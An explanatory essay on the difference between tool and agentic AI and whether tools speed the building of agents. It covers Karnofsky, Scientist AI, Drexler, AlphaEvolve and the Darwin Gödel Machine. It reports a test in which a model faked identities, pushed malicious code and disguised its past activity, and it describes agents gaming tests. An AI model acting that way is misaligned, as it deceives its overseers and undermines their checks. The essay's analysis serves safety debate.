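# Non-agentic AI and the building of agentic AI

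## What is the difference between a tool and an agent, and what is the worry?

A non-agentic artificial intelligence (AI) system, or tool AI, returns information, plans or code, and people decide what to do with it. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions with little human input. For example, a chatbot that explains a tax form is a tool, while a program that collects the records, fills in the form and files it is an agent. The leading AI companies now put much of their effort into agents.

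Some researchers regard that as a mistake. They would keep the most capable systems as tools, at least until someone knows how to control a highly capable agent. One objection is that a tool good enough to be worth having would also be good at AI research, which is how people build agents. Stopping at tools could then speed up the development of the agents that the policy's supporters want to prevent. Whether that would happen depends a good deal on how exactly tools differ from agents.

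### Karnofsky's proposal

The best-known version of the distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), an essay on the web forum LessWrong. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the safety of future superhuman AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections, which another forum user reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the Institute simply assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent.

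His counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps is not maximising anything that a trick would increase, so there is no reason for it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky then described the difference as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from a fixed data set D, which action A would most increase some quantity P. The tool then reports the calculation to a person, including what A is, what it would cause along the way and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A. If D is a map and traffic data and P is the shortness of the journey, the tool draws a route on a screen and the agent is a car that drives it. He argued that programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all existing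 software, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the range of human abilities) could probably run in "tool mode" as well. He was not highly confident that intelligence can always be split this way.

He also distinguished his idea from the "oracle" that people at the Institute had discussed. He took an oracle to be an agent with its own aims that humans confine and question, whereas a tool in his sense has no aims of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, doubted that this made the design problem much easier, and gave his full answer in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

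Karnofsky had already answered two arguments related to AI research. Some people thought that an AI capable of improving AI must end up as an agent. He replied that one could plug a tool into a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new, better tool. Others expected rival teams to build agents in a race for power. He replied that such teams would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the right remedy was security measures to stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent. So he accepted from the start that tools might help build stronger AI, but he relied on people to choose a tool as the end product and on security to restrain those who would not.

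### The components of agency

Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by the last step of a program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency more finely, into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. This account is the basis for the paper's proposal of Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that explains data and estimates probabilities.

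They define intelligence as knowledge and the ability to use it, including learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine how much it can change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Giving an AI permission to run code or send messages adds to its affordances.

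Goal-directedness is harder to define. Their test is whether a system prefers one outcome to another when the only difference between them is the preference itself. A chess program passes because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, fails if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but passes if its developers arbitrarily give one category twice the weight of another. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no goal of its own if it has only learned to predict human text. Companies usually go on to train it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, which adds goal-directedness. Even without that training, a user can write a goal into the input, and the model will continue the text much as a person with that goal would.

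Bengio and colleagues claim that humans could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would deal with most of the danger. Karnofsky's tool mode mainly removes affordances. Scientist AI would remove goal-directedness and limit affordances to reporting probabilities. Both proposals keep intelligence because it makes the system useful, but it is also the component that an AI researcher would want to borrow.

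The boundary is less sharp than either proposal implies. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, point out that a question-answering model in regular contact with the world is already a kind of agent, whose actions consist of text. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a wider move away from asking simply whether a system is an agent; Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for instance, profile a system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Karnofsky himself would have let a tool gather data through a few safe, pre-approved actions, and he expected people to stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. "Tool" and "agent" are best read as the two ends of a scale, and anyone who wants to permit one and ban the other has to choose a point along it.

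### One coding task, done both ways

Suppose a test shows that a hotel's booking software miscounts the nights of any stay that includes 29 February. The programmer who maintains the software pastes the faulty function and the error message into a chat window, and the model returns an explanation and a corrected function. She reads the correction, copies it into the file and runs the tests again. A second test now fails, and she decides whether to ask the model another question or fix the problem herself. This is advisory use, in which a person applies each output and the model never changes the booking software itself.

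Now suppose she types "find out why the tests fail and fix it" into a coding agent that uses the same model. The agent includes a scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds the model's outputs back to it, gives it memory and connects it to other software. The scaffold sends the model her instruction and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open the file that counts nights. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again. The loop continues through an edit, a test run, the second failure and another edit, until the tests pass or the loop reaches its limit. She sees only the finished change. This use is agentic because the AI carries out the whole task.

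The model has the same weights in both cases, so its intelligence has not changed. The scaffold supplied affordances, in the form of commands that actually run, and kept the same goal in front of the model throughout. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) draws the same distinction for software work, where a tool helps with a task that a human executes, while an agent takes an intention, plans, executes many steps and returns a candidate result for review. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of travel planning, in which a generative AI drafts an itinerary, while an agentic one also makes the bookings and checks them against the traveller's other plans.

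The difference lies partly outside the model, so whoever trains a tool cannot alone determine how others will use it. Bengio and colleagues concede this about their own design, Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, have outside code carry out the answers, and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues propose to address that risk with technical guardrails, tight security and law.

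### Scientist AI and the "AI scientists"

Scientist AI is easily confused with automated research systems, many of which have names like "AI scientist" or "co-scientist". Scientist AI is a proposed system that would only answer questions, while an automated research system is an agent that runs research tasks. Specialists confuse them too. Genewein and colleagues attribute the phrase "Scientist AI" to a 2024 paper by Lu and colleagues, which appears to be the paper on The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from the first idea to the written article.

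A system that gives its user a ranked list, as a tool would, may still be an agent. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave Google's Co-Scientist a problem that his team had spent most of a decade solving, how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Within two days he had five possible explanations in order of priority, and the top one matched his unpublished result. From the user's side, this was Karnofsky's tool mode, a ranked list for a human to consider. Internally, however, Co-Scientist directs a group of subagents that repeatedly generate, criticise and rank hypotheses, and Google DeepMind classes it as an agent, a system "given a goal and the tools to pursue it".

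Research groups also have a reason to give up the advisory arrangement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a team that began the year expecting to work closely with AI, with people supplying ideas and judgement and the AI supplying speed. After trying several existing systems, the team built its own, in which people directed the work and checked each result before it moved on. The team reports that the agents mostly sat waiting for people, and became far more productive once people stepped out of the process. This is one group's account, without a measured comparison, but a similar incentive exists wherever a person is the slowest part of a process. A systems administrator who commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012 said it was routine to write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input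 as possible.

### The case for tools, and the objection

People who want to stop at tools argue that it is hard to give an agent exactly the goals one intends. Staying switched on and gaining resources help a system reach almost any goal, so a capable agent with slightly wrong goals could come to resist correction. Bengio and colleagues think current training methods make this likely enough to call for precaution. Tests have begun to find worrying behaviour. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several fake identities, tried to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence, which is fair for a single test. Supporters of tools add that much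 of what people want from AI, such as faster medical research, depends more on understanding than on autonomous action. If those benefits are available without agents, governments may also find it easier to agree on a tool-only rule, meaning a law, treaty or norm that permits tool AI and bars agents above some level of capability.

A commenter on the reprint of Karnofsky's passage objected that "Tools can be used to build agents." This objection does not require the tool itself to misbehave. Bengio and colleagues even list AI research among the intended uses of Scientist AI, as a safer way to build smarter systems than having agents do the work. The objection has four steps.

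1. Tools speed up AI research. Researchers spend much of their time writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results, and a tool that drafts code and answers questions can shorten all of that work. If the gain is small, the rest of the argument has little to carry. The question that tests this step is *How much have AI tools sped up AI research so far?*

2. The research that speeds up includes what agents need. An agent consists of a capable model, a scaffold and training environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring in which the agent learns by trial and reward. A model that has become better at answering questions can serve as the core of an agent, and the other two parts are largely software. Two questions bear on this: *Which steps in building an agent can a tool carry out?* and *How does a tool become an agent, and can it write the code itself?*

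3. Someone will use the results to build agents. A rule restrains only those who obey it, and the temptation is large: the writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools in the market. Karnofsky's security measures would have to work here, which makes this a matter for *What would a tool-only rule have to forbid, and could it hold?*

4. So agents arrive sooner. The conclusion is a comparison, and it needs a second term. Agents might arrive sooner than in a world without advanced AI and still arrive later than in a world where companies build them directly and set them to work on AI research. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI would accelerate its own development most if it could automate the research fully, which a tool by definition does not do. The test is *Does faster research bring agents sooner, and sooner than what?*

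Someone who favours tools can reject any of these steps. They can also grant all four and reply that an earlier arrival matters less if people are better prepared for it. Karnofsky expected a tool-AGI to be so helpful in working out how to make agents safe that it would overtake all previous work on the problem. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on *Could tools speed up safety research more than the building of agents?*

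## Which steps in building an agent can a tool carry out?

To make a coding agent like the one that repaired the hotel's booking software, developers first train a base model on large amounts of text and code. They then gather more specialised training data, build environments for the model to practise in, and write a reward function that scores each attempt. They also choose a learning algorithm and its settings, test the result, and find enough chips. A tool can help with every step, since each involves writing code or predicting results. People still have to decide what they want, provide the computers and judge whether the agent is any good.

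People do not always have to step in between one output and the next, however. If a computer can score an answer automatically, ordinary code can ask a model for an answer, run it, record the score and ask for a better answer, repeating this for as long as the budget allows. Such a search program differs from a scaffold because the model never chooses what to do next. The program always asks for the same kind of thing, such as a faster version of one function. Several of the best-known experiments in automating AI research work this way.

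### The base model and its data

A base model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, comes later. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes it as the basis of modern reasoning models. A tool can write and debug the software that trains the base model and suggest changes to the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections. People choose the size of the model and the text it learns from, and they commit the money for the training run.

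Researchers have tried for decades to automate the design of neural networks. In Barret Zoph and Quoc Le's neural architecture search, published in 2016, one network, the controller, designs a second network. A program trains the second network and measures its accuracy on examples left out of its training. The controller receives that accuracy as its reward, so its later designs tend to be better. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists a 2017 follow-up among several examples of automated AI research. Drexler points out that people still had to define the search space, which is the set of parts and connections that the controller may use.

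After base training, developers add examples of the behaviour they want, such as programming problems with worked solutions. A tool can write these examples in finished form. A model can write a problem, a solution and a set of tests, and a short program can discard any solution that fails. The tests do not measure whether the problems resemble the work customers will bring, so people still have to look at samples and decide what is missing.

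### Environments and rewards

Learning to predict text does not reliably teach a model to complete a long task, so developers give it practice. For the fault with 29 February, the environment would be a copy of the booking software with the fault still in it, a list of commands the model may run, and a set of tests. The reward function could return 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training an agent takes a great many such exercises, and *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes the availability, variety and scalability of environments as a fundamental bottleneck.

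In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that bottleneck with a pipeline that generates environments as code. They produced 1,000 environments covering everyday situations. Each is a working program with its own database and a set of tools for the agent. The database makes scoring easier because a reward function can check it to see what the agent did. If the task were to move a dental appointment to Thursday, for example, the function could look up the appointment and check the day.

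Wang and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning in these generated environments alone and tested them on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They report that the agents did well on tasks unlike those they had trained on. This matters because generated exercises would be of little use if an agent learned only their quirks. The exercises covered everyday errands, so we can't tell from this result how well generated environments would teach an agent to do AI research.

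A tool can write an environment, because the work is ordinary programming and the environment does nothing until someone runs it. The finished code is mainly used to train agents, but a policy of building tools and not agents would hardly restrict this step.

Running the environments can also be slow, particularly when the agent's task is research. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), the agent writes something in each practice attempt and the environment runs it. Developers can scale up the writing easily, but the running does not scale as easily, so it ends up taking most of the time. The paper replaces real runs with the predictions of a world model, a network trained to predict what the environment would have returned. Training went three to four times as fast, and the agents did as well as, or better than, agents that had practised with real runs.

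A world model of this kind is a tool by almost any definition, since it takes in a proposed experiment and returns a forecast of the result. Here its forecasts trained an agent to do research. The gain applies to one stage in training one type of agent, so research as a whole would not necessarily go three times as fast. Developers also need some real results, if only to check the forecasts.

The reward function is short, but it is easy to get wrong. Eureka, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities published in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 wrote several candidate functions for each task. Eureka trained a robot with each one, then sent a summary of the results back to GPT-4, which wrote an improved batch. On most tasks, the robots learned better with these functions than with ones written by human experts. The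 researchers still supplied the measure of success for each task, and GPT-4 found a scoring rule that helped the robot achieve it efficiently.

Rewards are easier to set up for coding agents because tests can provide them. But an agent could score 1 by editing the tests, or by writing a function that returns the right number of nights only for the stays in the tests. A tool can search for such loopholes if someone asks it to. A person still has to decide whether an agent with a high score is doing what the developers want.

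### The learning algorithm and its settings

The learning algorithm turns rewards into changes in the model. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and let $\tau$ stand for one complete attempt at a task. If $R(\tau)$ is the reward for the attempt and $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the model would make it, then the simplest rule moves the weights in the direction

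$$R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

The second factor is the change in the weights that would make this attempt more likely. A reward of 1 therefore makes the model more likely to repeat the attempt, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Practical algorithms also use predictions, most commonly from a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. This lets the algorithm respond when an attempt is going better or worse than expected.

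Researchers have worked out most of these update rules by hand. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) instead had a program learn one entirely in toy environments. The rule then trained agents to play Atari video games to a non-trivial standard. The program also found its own alternative to the value function.

In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did the same on a much larger scale, with a method called DiscoRL. They replaced the equation for the update rule with a neural network, the meta-network, which takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network begins with random weights, so its first rule is useless. A large population of agents learns with this rule, each in its own environment. The program then calculates which change to the meta-network would have made the agents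 perform better, makes that change and repeats the process.

The team found its first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then tested it without adjustment on two other collections of games. For a second rule, Disco103, they added those collections to the training set. They tested both rules on three games that had not been used to find either rule, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the rules outperformed the best existing methods on some benchmarks and were competitive on others. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used in the search.

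The most important result for building agents may be that performance rose as the team used a larger, more varied and more complex set of environments. If that holds more widely, generated environments would help both to train agents and to find better ways to train them. The evidence so far comes from games, though, and a rule that trains good game players may not train good programmers. Other researchers can test this, since the team released the code and weights of Disco103. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with a hand-made algorithm in settings where several agents must work together. It also cites work by Li and colleagues, who used language models to search for algorithms for competitive games.

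The developers also have to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins. The learning rate, for instance, determines how far each update moves the weights. A tool can suggest sensible values from published work, and search programs have tested combinations for years. Drexler's list includes a 2017 method for this kind of search. People decide the range of values to try and how much computing time to use.

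### Testing the finished agent

Developers test an agent on tasks it has not seen, and record how often it succeeds and how it behaves along the way. A tool can write the tasks, grade the answers and pick out odd passages in the records of what the agent did. It can do this more cheaply than a person, which matters when the records run to thousands of pages.

The results are still hard to interpret. If the same model writes the test and forms the core of the agent, it may overlook the same problem in both roles. Someone also has to give the agent a safe place to act during the test and decide whether the results justify a release. Drexler expects people to do mostly this kind of work as they move from building the systems to describing tasks and evaluating performance.

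### Chips and computing time

A tool cannot make chips or pay for electricity, but it can help a developer get more out of the chips there are. The most detailed evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer programs. A person begins by giving it a description of the problem, a simple program that solves the problem badly, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any proposed solution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, sets out what happens next:

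1. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. If the program is correct and ranks highly enough, it goes into the database, where it may become the starting point for another round.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which a fast Gemini model supplies many ideas and a more powerful one supplies fewer, better ones. The system's database keeps some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

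Google DeepMind used this loop to find a better way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication, a calculation that neural networks perform constantly. The new method made that piece of code, or kernel, 23% faster, and so cut the training time of Gemini by 1%. The gap between the two numbers has a simple explanation. If a part of a process takes a fraction $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes

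$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p/s}$$

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. A gain of 1% from a kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast implies that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. A much better kernel could therefore never have saved more than about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise go to waste. Google had been using the rule for more than a year by May 2025. AlphaEvolve made the code for FlashAttention, a widely used method of running language models on graphics chips, up to 32.5% faster. It also proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip designers checked that the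 circuit still worked before the change went into a forthcoming chip.

AlphaEvolve can also work on the training procedure. In one experiment it started from the outline of a program that uses machine learning to search for new ways of multiplying matrices. Over 15 rounds it changed the optimiser (the part that adjusts the weights), the starting weights, the error measure and the search over hyperparameters. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which beat the best method known for that case. Developers must also choose an optimiser, an error measure and hyperparameters when they train an agent.

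A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular part of designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest language-type models. Google DeepMind reported these figures itself and chose which successes to publish. None of them shows how much faster AI research as a whole is going.

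CodeEvolve, an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve, provides some evidence from outside Google that the method works. It can run on models whose weights anyone may download. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched or beat Google's published scores for AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, though its developers did not run AlphaEvolve themselves. The result suggests that a search program of this kind does not need the most powerful private models.

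AlphaEvolve's users do a great deal of work before its search produces useful results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other experts use the system, found that they spent many months on this work. Their first descriptions left out constraints that they noticed only when they saw the results, so they changed the problem and the scoring and tried again. AlphaEvolve could produce candidate solutions quickly, but it could not identify the constraints the experts had left out.

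A search program needs an evaluator, which limits the steps it can take over. It works well on a kernel or a circuit because a computer can check the answer and measure how good it is. It is less useful for deciding what an agent should be able to do, since no evaluator exists until someone has made that decision.

### Tools, search programs and agents

The experiments are hard to sort into tools and agents. Google DeepMind calls AlphaEvolve an agent, and it fits a loose definition of one because it pursues a high score over many steps with little human input. But the language models inside it only return code, and a fixed program determines what happens to that code. The system cannot choose a different kind of action, such as looking something up or asking for more computing time, so it is better described as a search program built around a tool.

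| Work | What came out | What controlled the process | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search (2016) | Designs for networks | A search program with a trained controller | Search program |
| Eureka (2023) | Reward functions | A fixed loop around GPT-4 | Search program around a tool |
| Oh and colleagues (2025) | A learning rule | A search program that trained many game-playing agents | Search program with agents inside it |
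| Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) | Faster programs and a circuit design | An evolutionary loop around Gemini models | Search program around a tool |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 1,000 training environments | A pipeline that generates code | Work that a tool could do, used to train agents |
| *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) | Predicted results of experiments | A training program | Tool, used to train agents |

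DiscoRL, by Oh and colleagues, is the oddest case because its search needs agents: it derives the learning rule from their successes and failures. Those agents could only play games, so few people would regard them as dangerous. Anyone who wanted to allow the search but forbid agents would have to define "agent" by capability as well as structure.

None of the six needed a general-purpose agent that could run a research project from beginning to end. Such agents exist, and some write scaffolds for other agents, but developers can automate a good part of the work without them.

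### Drexler's argument and the main reply

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has shortened the training of Gemini models, a small example of a process that Drexler described in 2019. He was responding to an idea, dating back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Drexler thought this feedback was plausible but did not require the single agent that many writers had assumed, one that improves itself until nobody can control it.

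Drexler argues that agents are "useful products, not necessary components" of AI research. In his account, this research consists of tasks such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. These tasks depend on one another only loosely, and none requires a system that can do everything. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these too, and each improvement makes the next round of research faster. The technology as a whole then improves itself, although no system within it rewrites its own code.

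He adds that a self-improving agent would be harder to build than the separate services, because someone would have to combine the same abilities in one system and make it act independently. It would also add little. A customer who wants a car driven or a spacecraft designed needs a service that does it, and if one of the available services develops new ones, the customer can get whatever the agent might have provided.

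Drexler's services include both tools and stable agents that carry out defined tasks. His argument shows that fast AI research does not require an open-ended agent that changes itself and pursues its own goals in the world. It leaves open whether research could go equally fast if people had to apply every output by hand. Drexler expects people to play only a small part in basic research. He reasons that a better training algorithm does not affect the world until someone uses it in a product, so people can concentrate their oversight on the products.

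This is a mixed result for supporters of tools. If Drexler is right, the world could avoid dangerous agents without giving up the benefits of rapid progress. But he acknowledges that the same progress would make the most worrying agents easier to build, even as they became less useful. He relies on their reduced usefulness, and on strong AI-based security, to prevent a disaster.

The main reply is that agents would remain useful, including for research. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the ability to choose actions makes a system better at learning as well as at acting. Some data points are more informative than others, so a system that can pick its own data needs less of it. The same applies to choosing hyperparameters, architectures and how long to spend on a question. He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool,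 and better wherever actions help, because an agent can always limit itself to answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act.

The experiments support part of this. Architecture search and AlphaEvolve succeed because they can try something, look at the score and choose what to try next, and a model that answered only once would do worse. But both choose from a fixed set of actions within a narrow search. Branwen counts even attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input, as a form of action, and by that definition nearly every modern chatbot is already partly an agent. His argument shows that choosing helps, but not whether a general agent has to make the choices or whether Drexler's collection of specialised services can make them.

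Branwen's economic argument, which rests on Amdahl's law, is harder for Drexler to answer. If a person accounts for half of the time a process takes, no improvement in the rest can make the process more than twice as fast. As the automated part speeds up, replacing the person becomes more valuable, even with a system that does the job somewhat worse. The months that experts spend describing a problem for AlphaEvolve are an obvious target. A developer who wanted to save that time would look for a system that could try out a description, study the results and revise it without asking anyone, which would make it an agent.

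Large language models have weakened Drexler's case in another way. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with much of his report but criticises it for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many purposes. The post describes an impression from the report that each task in the economy would have a separate model. Such specialists would be hard to combine into a capable agent. But a model that can write a reward function, a training environment and a faster kernel already has most of the abilities a coding agent needs, and its developer can let it run the code itself and see what it does without training a new model.

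## How does a tool become an agent, and can it write the code itself?

A programmer can turn a tool into an agent by putting the model in a loop, as in the repair of the hotel's booking software. A scaffold for that job could be as short as this:

```
goal = "Find out why the tests fail and fix it"
rules = "Reply with one command from this list, or FINISHED: ..."
memory = ""
repeat up to 50 times:
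    reply = model(goal + rules + memory)
    if reply is "FINISHED": stop
    if reply is on the list: result = run(reply)
    else: result = "That command is not available"
    memory = memory + reply + result
    if memory is too long: memory = model("Summarise: " + memory)
```

The `memory` variable holds the model's earlier replies and their results, so the model has a record that its first correction made a second test fail. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the last line shortens this record when it grows too long.

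The `run(reply)` line, which carries out the command, makes the most difference. If the programmer replaced it with code that showed her the reply and waited for her to type in the result, the rest of the program could stay the same, and she would be back to advisory use. Commercial scaffolds are much longer because they also check permissions, search large collections of files and undo mistakes, but they are built around the same loop.

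A tool can easily write these ten lines. Most chatbots that can program will write something similar on request without taking any action themselves, because a person still has to save the file and run it. The harder questions are whether such a simple loop makes a good agent, and whether a model can write a better scaffold than people can.

### Scientist AI in the loop

Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to start from scratch with every query, so that identical queries get the same answer. They explain that an agent typically keeps an internal state that stores its goals and situation and changes as new observations arrive. Feeding Scientist AI's outputs and new observations back into the next query would make it an agent, which they aim to avoid, at least when they want to use the system in a purely non-agentic way.

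A model that starts from scratch each time can still be turned into an agent. The model in the pseudocode starts from scratch on every call, and the memory is in the scaffold, which belongs to whoever runs the system. Starting from scratch is better suited to preventing a model from developing aims of its own and keeping them from one conversation to the next.

Scientist AI would return probabilities rather than commands, so its scaffold would need an extra step. The scaffold could list several commands, get the probability that each one leads to a working program, and run the most promising. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents, even though the system's training involves no reward.

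### AutoGPT and what the loop lacked

The best-known early attempt at this conversion was AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in goals, and the scaffold prompted GPT-4 for its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and the next command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running a Python program. Each command ran only after the user approved it, unless the user had switched on a "continuous" mode. Within weeks AutoGPT was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

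AutoGPT had everything in the ten-line program and was plainly an agent, but it rarely finished anything difficult. It tended to repeat itself, lose track of its goal or declare success too early. One reason is that a small chance of error at each step adds up. If a task takes $n$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, then the chance of finishing is $p^n$. Over 20 steps, that is 36% if $p$ is 95% and 82% if $p$ is 99%.

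The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes, but early models were not good at that. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict text and then to give answers that people rated highly, and neither kind of training depends much on what happens twenty steps later. Mistakes also stayed in the agent's memory, and because language models tend to continue the pattern of a text, a record full of failed searches made another failed search more likely. The version of GPT-4 available to most people could take in only about 6,000 words at once, and the results of a few web searches could fill that space.

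Later models practised long tasks in training environments. Rerunning the tests after an edit or abandoning a failing approach earns more reward than stopping too soon, so training makes these habits more common. Developers also taught models to write commands in a consistent format and greatly increased the amount of text they could take in.

A model trained only to answer questions will probably make a worse agent than one that has practised acting, which is somewhat reassuring for people who favour tools. But the reassurance is limited, because the extra training builds on a base model that the tool's developer has already paid to train, and tools can help with much of the remaining work.

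### The first models to write scaffolds

People wrote AutoGPT's scaffold. Later in 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft Research published the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, in which GPT-4 revised the scaffold. They started with a short program, the improver, that took a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asked GPT-4 for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved other programs.

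GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use standard search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and vary the best solutions so far. The new improvers also did better than the original on tasks not used in the search. GPT-4 itself did not change, so Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI would keep making itself more intelligent.

The next year, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune applied a similar idea to whole agents in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They had GPT-4o write an agent as a short program. A fixed program tested the agent, added it and its score to an archive, and then prompted GPT-4o with the archive to write another. The agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. The best one outscored the best human-designed agents by around 14 percentage points on tests of reading comprehension and mathematics, and each search cost a few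 hundred dollars. The search could change an agent's instructions and the order of its steps, but not the weights of either model.

In both experiments, the model that wrote the code only returned text. Both were search programs built around a tool, like AlphaEvolve, but they designed agents or parts of agents. A tool with no affordances of its own can therefore do this work if someone runs the search.

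### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, so the agent is also its own designer. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

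The first agent had a simple scaffold with just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the changes. Each round went as follows:

1. A program picked an agent from an archive, which at first held only the original.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the agent had failed and proposed one general improvement to the scaffold.
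3. The agent wrote that improvement into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The program tested the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it did well.
5. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive. About half of the new agents passed this check on SWE-bench, a set of real faults from open-source Python projects.

The program didn't always pick the best agent. It gave an agent with score $\alpha$ and $n$ working descendants the weight

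$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

and made its chance of selection proportional to that weight. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no descendants gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a new agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has nine descendants, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely. This matters because a change that lowers the score at first can make a better agent possible later. When the program always built on the latest agent instead, the best score on SWE-bench reached only 23%.

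After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. The best open-source agent designed by people, using the same version of Claude, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Most of the useful changes were fairly ordinary. The agent could now view part of a file and replace a few words, where before it had to overwrite the whole file. It made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. It also checked whether it had changed anything besides the tests, and tried again if not. In the hotel's case, this check would catch an agent that claimed to have fixed the 29 February fault without touching the booking software.

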